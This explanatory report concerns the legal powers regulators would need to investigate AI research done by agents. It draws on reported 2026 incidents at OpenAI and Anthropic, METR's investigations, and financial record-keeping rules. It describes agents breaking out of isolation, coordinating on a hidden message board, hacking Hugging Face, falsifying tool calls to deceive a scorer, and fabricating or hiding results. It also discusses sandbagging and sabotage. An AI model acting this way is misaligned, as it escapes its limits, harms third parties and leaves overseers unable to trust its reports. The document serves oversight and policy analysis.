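# Investigative powers a regulator would need to examine research done by AI agents

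## What there is to investigate when AI agents do the research

An investigative power is a public authority's legal right to obtain evidence from a person or firm, backed by a penalty for refusal. Bank supervisors use such powers to read internal records and question employees, and nuclear regulators use them to inspect how plants run. The companies that develop the most capable AI models give a growing part of their research to AI agents, which write code, run experiments and report findings. Some of those findings concern whether the companies' models are safe. A regulator who doubted such a finding would have the unfamiliar task of examining work that no person carried out and that perhaps no person has read in full.

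### How a research agent works

An AI research agent is an AI model that carries out research tasks using tools and with some autonomy. The model by itself only produces text. A surrounding program carries out any request in that text to run a command or open a file, then passes the output back to the model. Each such action is a tool call. The cycle repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished or its time or budget runs out. Most current models also write out reasoning before they act or answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is "raw" if nobody has summarised or edited it.

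Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model could learn as well from half the training data. She describes the goal to an agent in a few sentences, and the agent draws up a plan, writes code to select the data, starts several small training runs, compares the scores, repeats the runs that crashed and writes a summary. It can also pass parts of the job to other agents, each with its own instructions. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Claude's developer Anthropic, reports that staff copied short pieces of code out of chatbots between 2023 and 2025, whereas agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

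Agents' assignments can last for days. According to the newsletter MINT Research, Peter Kirgis of Princeton University and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with a virtual machine, access to specialised chips, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days to work.

Agents inside an AI company can usually reach much more than a customer's chatbot can. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within the company, whether or not the public ever gets it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists what a developer may grant an internal system but would never grant a customer's chatbot: access to the company's private code, permission to change experimental code and launch training runs, and connections to other internal AI systems. Developers also use "helpful-only" versions of models internally, built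 to comply with any request. Outsiders learn about a released product from its users, independent researchers and the press. They have no such sources for internal use, so a regulator cannot find out independently which systems a company runs or what they do.

### The traces a run leaves

Because an agent acts only through software, nearly everything it does can leave a record. The main kinds are these:

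| Trace | What it contains | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The record of one agent run: instructions, reasoning, tool calls and the outputs returned | The developer |
| Messages | What agents wrote to each other and to staff | The developer, or the supplier of its messaging service |
| Code history | Each change to the code, with its time and the account that made it | The developer, or the company that hosts its code |
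| Experiment outputs | Scores, test answers and error reports, including those of abandoned runs | The developer |
| Compute records | Which job ran on which chips, when and for how long | The developer, and the cloud company if it rents the machines |
| Checkpoints | Saved copies of a model's weights (its learned numbers) at one moment, from which the model can run again | The developer |

The term "agent logs" covers all records of what agents did: transcripts, messages between agents, and the separate records kept by the systems they used. The separate records matter because an agent's own summary may be wrong. If a write-up mentions four experiments and the compute records show ninety jobs, the investigator can ask why the numbers differ.

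Developers already keep and search much of this material for their own purposes. For *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of research work, counted how often people had to step in, and charted the computing power it gave to different classes of model over the summer. It could not have done this without detailed logs. However, OpenAI notes that its measures capture most agent use but not all of it, since the tools change so quickly.

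### How much of the research agents do

OpenAI calculated that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Running time is a loose measure of work done, since an agent can spend a night on an approach that fails, and OpenAI does not expect research progress to keep pace with these numbers. Over the preceding six months, people had still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

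On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a different measure, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous work). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. The AI at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, but Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any of Anthropic's AI research and development.

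All these figures come from the companies themselves, and both companies used AI to produce some of them. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether its agents had succeeded. Anthropic had Claude rate 378 kinds of task from internal records. Globaia, which charts published data on AI, reports that Claude's ratings matched those of staff exactly 59% of the time and came within one level 97% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. The ratings are therefore about as consistent as one could hope for, but both sets came from within Anthropic. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. The closest thing to an outside check is an assessment by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research),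 a nonprofit evaluator that Anthropic invited in. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

For an investigator, the amount of activity may matter more than the percentages. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automatic monitor screened each action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system read the transcripts afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week, of which about 50 went to a human reviewer. Globaia reports that one or two in every thousand transcripts were flagged, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million, so the monitoring system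 sends a person about one transcript in every one to two million. People also check agents' work in other ways, mainly by reviewing code, but they are falling behind there too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new bottleneck at the company.

### The questions an investigator would ask

In an invented example, a developer is training a new model that, in about 8% of test scenarios, gives its operators a false account of what it has done. A researcher asks a group of agents to find a change in training that removes this behaviour. Six days later the agents report that they have succeeded, because the model gave no false account in any of 50 scenarios after their change. The researcher reads and approves the write-up, and the developer repeats the finding in its safety report. The regulator receives the safety report and doubts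 the finding.

An investigator would need to check whether the reported result is true. It could be false without any bad conduct. Suppose the change did nothing and the model still deceives in 8% of scenarios. The chance of seeing no deception in 50 scenarios is 0.92^50, or about 1.55%, so one clean test would be fair evidence that the change worked. But if the agents tried 60 useless changes and tested each one separately in the same way, the chance that at least one would look like a complete success is 1 − (1 − 0.0155)^60, or about 61%. Someone who reads only about the winning change cannot tell which of these situations produced it, but an investigator can find the number of attempts in the logs.

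The trial by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that AI agents may well produce ordinary bad research. MINT Research reports that the agents completed the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". The trial covered only five runs on two papers, and the team acknowledges that it already doubted AI would soon be able to improve itself. Even so, successful engineering is weak evidence that the science is sound, and a safety finding depends on both.

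An investigator would need to ask whether the agents cheated or withheld effort. Researchers use "reward hacking" for a model getting a good score by exploiting how a task is measured, and "sandbagging" for a model deliberately performing below its ability. In the invented case, the agents might have trained the new model on the 50 test scenarios, so that it behaves well only in those. They might also have altered the scoring program, or made only a token search for remaining deception. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a post on the automation of AI research, raises the possibility that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments, which test whether models pursue the goals their developers intend.

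A half-hearted search is harder to prove than a wrong result because it looks much like an incompetent one, whereas an altered scoring program would show in the code history. Even Kirgis and his coauthors, who ran the trial themselves, disagree over whether their agents failed because they lacked creativity, reasoned poorly, or became locked into an early idea.

A regulator would need to establish whether the agents acted outside their instructions, because a correct result can come from a run in which they used machines, data or passwords that nobody had given them. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down a service it used for training. In early September evidence emerged that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page of a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it, as Fortune (2026) reported.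 OpenAI has since promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour and began with six, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, but the company still chooses what goes into them.

A finished paper or safety report is a poor place to look for any of these answers, because it is only a selection from the record, and in the invented case the agents whose conduct is in question made the selection. Reports written by people have a related weakness. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the survey's sample size, wording and other flaws. METR also had a "significant issue" with how Anthropic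 presented evidence in summary. A careful reader can find such weaknesses in a report, but the report does not contain the evidence needed to fix them.

Better reports would help somewhat. According to MINT Research, Rui Meng and colleagues at Google Cloud AI Research have built ScientistOne, a system that ties each research claim to evidence an auditor can replay. If the agents in the invented case had worked this way, the regulator could rerun the 50 scenarios, but it would still need to know about the other 59 changes.

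### What counts as an investigative power

The regulator in the invented case could use an information demand, a binding order to hand over documents, data or answers, to obtain the transcripts of every change the agents tried. In the United States, an agency can often issue one as an administrative subpoena, without first going to a judge. The regulator could also issue a preservation order, which forbids a firm to delete or alter named evidence, such as the checkpoint saved just before the training change. In an on-site inspection, officials enter the firm's premises or internal systems. Some nuclear plants and banks have a resident inspector, an official stationed there permanently. Officials may also have the right to question staff, such as the researcher who approved the write-up.

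Auditing and licensing both differ from investigation. An auditor compares a firm's account with a standard, usually under a contract with the firm that limits what the auditor can see. A licensing body decides in advance whether a firm may carry on an activity. A licence can require the holder to open its files, but permission alone provides no evidence of what happened on a given day.

Voluntary access can be extensive, and some of the most informative outside work on AI developers has depended on it. An embedded evaluator, for example, is an outside assessor who works inside a company by agreement, without legal powers and within limits the developer sets. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that after METR's assessment of November 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted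 that this made METR's work harder for others to check. His reasons were commercial sensitivity and the risk of showing competitors how to go faster. Both are reasonable grounds for withholding material from the public, but they are weaker when a regulator bound to confidentiality asks for it.

### The case for supervising developers

These powers are of little use to an authority that does not know when to use them. Kwon and Casper describe this problem as circular, because oversight of internal systems requires information that only oversight could compel companies to disclose. One solution is to give officials ongoing visibility into the company before anything goes wrong.

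In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes supervision, which he defines as strong powers to gather information combined with discretion to act on what officials learn. Bank supervisors review internal documents, interview employees at all levels and can demand changes when they see a worrying pattern. Unlike ordinary investigators, they don't need to suspect an offence first. For AI, Wills would have the legislature prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Developers would first file regular reports. Supervisors could then request more information about whatever concerned them and sit in on internal meetings. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require modifications or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

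Wills's main argument for supervision is that nobody yet knows which risks from advanced AI will prove serious. Fixed rules written now may soon be obsolete, whereas supervisors can learn first and tighten requirements later. They could also find out about capabilities that a company has not announced and, most relevant to research agents, monitor how developers themselves use AI tools. In the full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends supervision only where no other approach can achieve the regulator's aim, where the aim outweighs the danger of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could succeed.

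In an essay on the forum LessWrong, Michael Bennett builds on Wills by asking why finance and nuclear power are supervised continuously, by officials dedicated to particular firms, when most industries are not. His answer is high stakes, complexity and speed. A bank, for example, can fail between two annual inspections. Such supervision is expensive, so it also helps if there are few firms. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight most important bank holding companies. Bennett counts three to six American companies at the frontier of AI. He cautions that his method has a weakness, because these regimes may reflect politics and public fear as well as good design.

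The small number of firms also affects whom the law should cover. The EU AI Act attaches duties to general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and how far those duties apply to models used only in-house remains untested. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose covering large developers as companies instead, for example once their annual spending on AI research passes a threshold. One of their reasons concerns automated research. If a model above a legal limit on training compute discovers a better design, the developer could use that design to train a powerful model that stays below the limit. Under a law that covers individual models, regulators would have to decide whether the second model inherits the status of the first, which they would not need to do if the law covered the company.

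The comparison with banks and reactors is weakest on measurement. Finance has Value at Risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period at a given probability, and nuclear engineers use core damage frequency, the expected rate of accidents that damage a reactor's core. AI has no agreed equivalent. Ball and Ramakrishnan call the nature of dangerous model properties "murky and contested". Bennett replies that this favours flexible supervision over fixed rules, which is true, but flexibility has limits. A regulator can find out how many training changes the agents tried, or whether the test scenarios had leaked into the training data, without an agreed measure of safety. But whether 50 scenarios are a sound test of deception is a scientific dispute that no legal power will settle.

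Close supervision also risks regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the interests of the firms they oversee. Wills thinks the risk is greatest where firms can pay far more than the state, as AI developers can. He also warns that supervisors may make arbitrary decisions, leave companies unsure how to comply, and become a target for hackers because of what they know. Financial and nuclear regulators have developed partial remedies for capture. They can rotate supervisors between firms at least every five years, make them wait before taking a job with a company they supervised, and examine one issue across several firms at once.

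None of these remedies addresses the supervisor's dependence on the firm's own tools. Bank supervisors already rely on material that banks have sorted for them, as Bennett concedes, because there is too much to read. A supervisor of AI developers would face tens of millions of transcripts a week and would rely far more heavily on the developer's filters, unless it had the staff and software to search the logs itself.

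## What outside investigators could see at OpenAI and Anthropic without legal powers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited three outside researchers into its offices to study what the agents had done and why. Over the following months, Anthropic gave METR internal data on the pace of its research, and later gave six METR employees laptops, office space and much the same access as its own risk staff. None of the outsiders had legal powers, and they worked on terms the companies had accepted. Their experience indicates how much a regulator could learn by asking.

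### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks from 7 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be solved in the required way.

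OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

After reading the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how an automated scorer worked. The agents believed this scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly, which they had inferred from the paper describing ExploitGym. Early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had said the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. But within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce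 the flag for any task. OpenAI had not included any check on how flags were obtained, so the agents could have got full marks just by submitting them.

Hugging Face's forensic analysis, which The Decoder summarises, counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face could not have found the reasoning behind those actions by itself, because it was in OpenAI's records. The same records showed that agents had recognised the attack as outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part anyway.

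### Six days on OpenAI's premises

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Wijk and colleagues reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work that evening. The original plan gave them two days. Their first evidence was about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in.

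After the three raised questions about how OpenAI had put this set together, the company invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In their second report to OpenAI, they noted that the evidence was still incomplete. OpenAI invited them again on 15 and 16 August and provided 1,196 transcripts, which it had chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts, all with raw chains of thought.

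The extra visits let the investigators correct a basic mistake. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing on the message board, and they at first thought it was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. They didn't learn until the third visit that it was the name of an agent, which had directed hundreds of others and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. If the investigation had ended after two days, the published account might have left out one of the main organisers.

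The investigators also estimated how much evidence they lacked. They took 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but because many transcripts had small gaps, the set contained only a little over 90% of that activity. A regulator could use the same method whenever two systems have recorded the same events, without relying on the company's assurance that the files are complete.

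Nine OpenAI researchers also spoke to the team in some depth. The company did not pay METR, but it gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by the team's estimate. It also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of a word).

The team needed this because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about six days to finish, which was all the time the investigators had on site.

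The agreement limited them to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what happened in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The first six resemble questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

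### What the investigators could not establish

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It explained that a model first gained administrator access to the software store on 26 June, and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The investigators had no mandate to check whether an agent had gained such access earlier. The dates also excluded two episodes that OpenAI has described publicly. Agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May, and after 13 July they compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

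The agreement ruled out several subjects. The team did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned remedies. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume such tests would need most of this information.

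The investigators also could not run the main model involved in the attack. About 95% of the agents were copies of HPIM ("highly-persistent internal model"), an unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted HPIM and told the team that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution against another attack, but it meant the team could not test whether HPIM would behave the same way in a similar situation.

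The team could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask the company's staff for data. The investigators therefore relied on OpenAI's word for several points, including that the transcripts were unedited, although they noticed no sign of editing. OpenAI also assured them that they were missing no critical steps from the days before 6 July. They could not confirm this from the message board, because OpenAI had replaced the software store on 6 July while dealing with a security problem, which erased the messages in it. The investigators saw one transcript from before that date.

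Transcripts could be inaccurate even if nobody at OpenAI had edited them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls. Agents had falsified the calls to test ways of deceiving the scorer they expected. Every case the investigators found was small and obvious, but they acknowledge that they could have missed more skilful falsification. Tamper-evident records, which reveal later changes, would address part of this problem.

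The investigators also could not rule out that agents had deleted or changed something important on the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By then, agents had obtained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The investigators thought it unlikely, because the agents had little reason to do so.

The team relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the material. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also supplied about 5% of the attackers, and produced well over a thousand pages. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The team did not notice some of the errors for a while and expects that others remain.

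The more worrying weakness was that the analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were examining. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The team had a second agent review the episode, and it replied that the first analysis might have been too harsh, since the attacker had obtained approval from the other agents on the message board. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

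The investigators thought a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But they did not have that time, and a regulator facing an incident of this size would not have it either.

### The access METR had asked for

On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a list of what it thinks outsiders need to investigate an AI agent's misconduct. The table compares that list, as The Decoder reports it, with what Wijk and colleagues received.

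| What METR said investigators need | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5% of the agents), but not HPIM (about 95%) |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, containing just over 90% of the message board activity from 7 to 13 July |
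| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Permission to run AI classifiers over training data, for example to count similar incidents during training | Outside the agreed scope |
| For the most thorough investigations, ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site between 29 July and 16 August |

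METR had also suggested that a narrower initial inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner. OpenAI gave generous access by that standard, enough for the investigators to describe the attack in detail and correct the early account of its motive. But it gave them almost nothing that would help explain why its training had produced agents that behaved this way, and without that explanation outsiders cannot judge whether its remedies will work.

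### The dispute over independence

Readers disagreed about what to call the result. In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation*, one critic complained that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. The critic also argued that using a model involved in the attack to analyse the transcripts would fail badly if the models really were scheming together. Another commenter asked whether the team could have used a different company's model, which would have reduced this risk.

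Another critic said the report was not independent in any sense, because OpenAI could remove material it disliked and could decline to invite METR or anyone else after the next incident. The critic praised the authors' work but blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The critic proposed giving investigators access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates aircraft accidents, with legislation to require it after serious incidents if companies would not agree.

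Others defended the exercise. One pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return when their evidence was not enough. Another thought the report was limited but much better than an account from OpenAI alone.

The investigators disclose that OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. OpenAI limited direct quotation of the agents' raw reasoning to 30 extracts, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed details of how it had trained and used HPIM. It also commented on emphasis and tone, among other things, and the investigators made some changes in response. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flag in the text.

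METR depends on good relations with the companies. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledge that this affected their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

This admission supports part of the critics' case. No one has pointed to a false finding, and a company that wanted to hide the facts probably would not have handed over a thousand more transcripts after the investigators complained. But the investigators had a reason to soften their report, and a reader cannot tell which passages it affected. METR's concern is also reasonable, because a company that grants access voluntarily may well refuse it after a harsh report. An inspector with a legal right to return would not have that concern.

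### METR's reviews at Anthropic and other companies

METR had examined agents inside AI companies before the attack. METR's *Progress Report March - June 2026* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, and to private information such as how staff used them, for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, David Rein worked inside Anthropic as a red-teamer, playing the attacker to look for weaknesses, and found several that models could exploit.

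The Frontier Risk Report also documented 44 incidents in which agents had knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Some had fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done, The Decoder reports. This is the conduct a regulator would most want to know about when agents do safety research. Each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence METR published, according to METR's summary on backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Few outsiders could attempt a comparison across four competitors, and METR could make it only because all four agreed.

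METR's next review examined a single company's research in much more depth. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR accepted free tokens but no payment, as it had with OpenAI. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR called its access to internal data "unprecedented".

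Some of what METR saw was not public. The systems behind the faster progress included unreleased Anthropic models whose training had finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which was less reassuring than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research but "not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

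The factor of two mattered because Anthropic uses an early warning threshold to monitor its own risks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the danger of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. A regulator with only the public report would have had less reason to ask whether they had.

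METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the redactions Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended covered most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the removed material included METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

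The missing evidence matters more because METR's main estimate depends on how METR calculates it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR put the recent growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. To judge which estimate is right, an outside statistician would need the data that Anthropic removed.

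Anthropic agreed to wider access while this review was still going on. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team would have "employee-like" access, and explained that it could not publish all the information relevant to its safety work. It wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. ETV Bharat reports that McCandlish later described the 11-week review as separate from this arrangement.

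Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. METR can also publish on much better terms than outside investigators had in the earlier cases. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can still remove limited categories of material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model design. METR may describe what Anthropic has removed and say whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

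METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. UA.News describes two lower tiers at Anthropic. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. OpenAI has promised to adopt a similar approach to embedded evaluators.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the use of resident inspectors at the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established process (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Krell still preferred the arrangement to having none.

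It may also let outsiders examine misconduct by Anthropic's own agents, some of which have escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. The November assessment covered the pace of research, and The Indian Express reports that METR's inquiry into hacking by AI agents is a separate project.

### What compulsion would change

A legal power would matter most in deciding what an investigation covers. A regulator with the power to demand information could have traced the message boards at OpenAI back to May, examined the agents' role in the later compromise of the company's own infrastructure, and required data about HPIM's training. It could also have ordered OpenAI to keep a checkpoint of the model available for supervised tests, so that investigators could still examine the model after it was secured.

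Legal compulsion would also make a company's assurances more credible. OpenAI told the investigators that their transcripts were unedited and that the investigators were missing nothing critical from the days before 6 July. There is no evidence that either statement was false, but OpenAI risked only embarrassment if it was wrong. If the law punished false or incomplete answers, a company would have a strong reason to check its answers before giving them.

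METR can examine only developers that volunteer, and they can later withdraw access. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord that promises outside evaluation, but the accord is voluntary. A company is most likely to withdraw access when it has something to hide or is under severe commercial pressure, which is when a regulator would especially need it.

The public might gain less from compelled disclosure than the regulator would, because officials bound to confidentiality could not publish the trade secrets they saw. But someone other than the company would decide what to withhold, and a second team of officials could check the first team's conclusions against the full evidence.

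A legal order could not have recovered the messages OpenAI erased on 6 July, more than three weeks before the investigators arrived. A preservation order would have helped only if a regulator had known to issue it before they were erased. Legal powers also would not have solved the technical problems, such as correcting the falsified tool calls or making GPT-5.6 Sol more reliable at reading transcripts.

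Some disagreements would remain even with complete access. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Officials reading the same material would probably be uncertain too, and might have less expertise.

Compulsion could also make conversations with staff less useful. The team at OpenAI learned a good deal from researchers who willingly explained how they had assembled the data. People who face penalties for a wrong answer tend to say less and bring a lawyer. A regulator would therefore do well to start with the kind of informal help that Wijk and colleagues received, and use its formal powers only if a company refuses.

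## Demanding, protecting and reading agent logs

Brokers in the United States must keep certain records whether or not anyone suspects them of wrongdoing. Deleting those records early is illegal, even if they contain nothing incriminating. A similar duty could have protected the messages OpenAI erased on 6 July 2026, three weeks before the outside investigators arrived. A regulator's power to demand agent logs would often be of little use without such a duty, because the logs could already have been deleted. The duty would also leave the regulator with far more text than its staff could read.

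### Record-keeping in finance

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs brokers' records through two linked rules. Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker must create, as set out in *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* on eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. Rule 17a-4 covers how long the broker must keep them and in what form. According to eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, brokers must keep basic ledgers for six years and many other records for three, with the first two years in an easily accessible place. The three-year group includes all business communications, including memos between colleagues, and the working papers behind internal audits.

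A broker can store these records electronically either in a format that nobody can overwrite or erase, or in an ordinary system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must capture every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it, so that an examiner can recreate the original. Brokers had only the first option until the SEC amended the rule in 2022. The SEC says in its *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025) that it designed the audit-trail option to take account of two decades of advances in record-keeping technology. This option would suit AI developers, whose logs sit in databases that staff use every day. But it depends on keeping the audit trail away from anyone who might want to alter it, including the agents.

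A broker must be ready to produce any stored record immediately, in both human-readable and usable electronic form, along with whatever an examiner needs to find it. A senior manager or an outside party signs a standing promise to supply records if the firm fails to. Companies that store a broker's records also file undertakings with the SEC. An AI regulator would need similar promises from the cloud companies and code-hosting services that hold developers' logs.

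The SEC can punish a failure to keep records without proving any other offence. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay $125 million because it had not preserved messages about business that its staff sent by WhatsApp, text message and personal email. AI agents can also communicate outside official channels. OpenAI's agents improvised a message board in a store of software packages, which a rule limited to official channels would have missed. A record-keeping duty for AI developers would have to cover anything one agent writes for another to read, wherever it writes it.

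### How an information demand works

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can issue a civil investigative demand. The commission first passes a resolution authorising the investigation, and a commissioner signs the demand. The demand must state the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply, describe the material precisely enough for the recipient to identify it, and set a deadline. The two sides' lawyers usually then negotiate its scope, and the company can petition the commission to narrow or cancel it. If the company still refuses, the FTC cannot punish it directly and must ask a federal court to order compliance. The court will check, among other things, that the request is relevant and not too burdensome. If the company defies the court's order, it risks penalties for contempt.

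In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can require information from a firm it regulates by sending a written notice under section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. A court can treat an unexcused refusal as contempt. Knowingly giving the regulator false information is a crime, and so is destroying documents to obstruct an investigation.

However, such demands can only produce records that still exist. If a developer's systems delete transcripts after 30 days and the regulator asks for one on day 40, the company can truthfully reply that it no longer has it. Unless the company had a duty to keep the transcript, it may have done nothing illegal. A preservation order would stop further deletion but would not recover transcripts already deleted.

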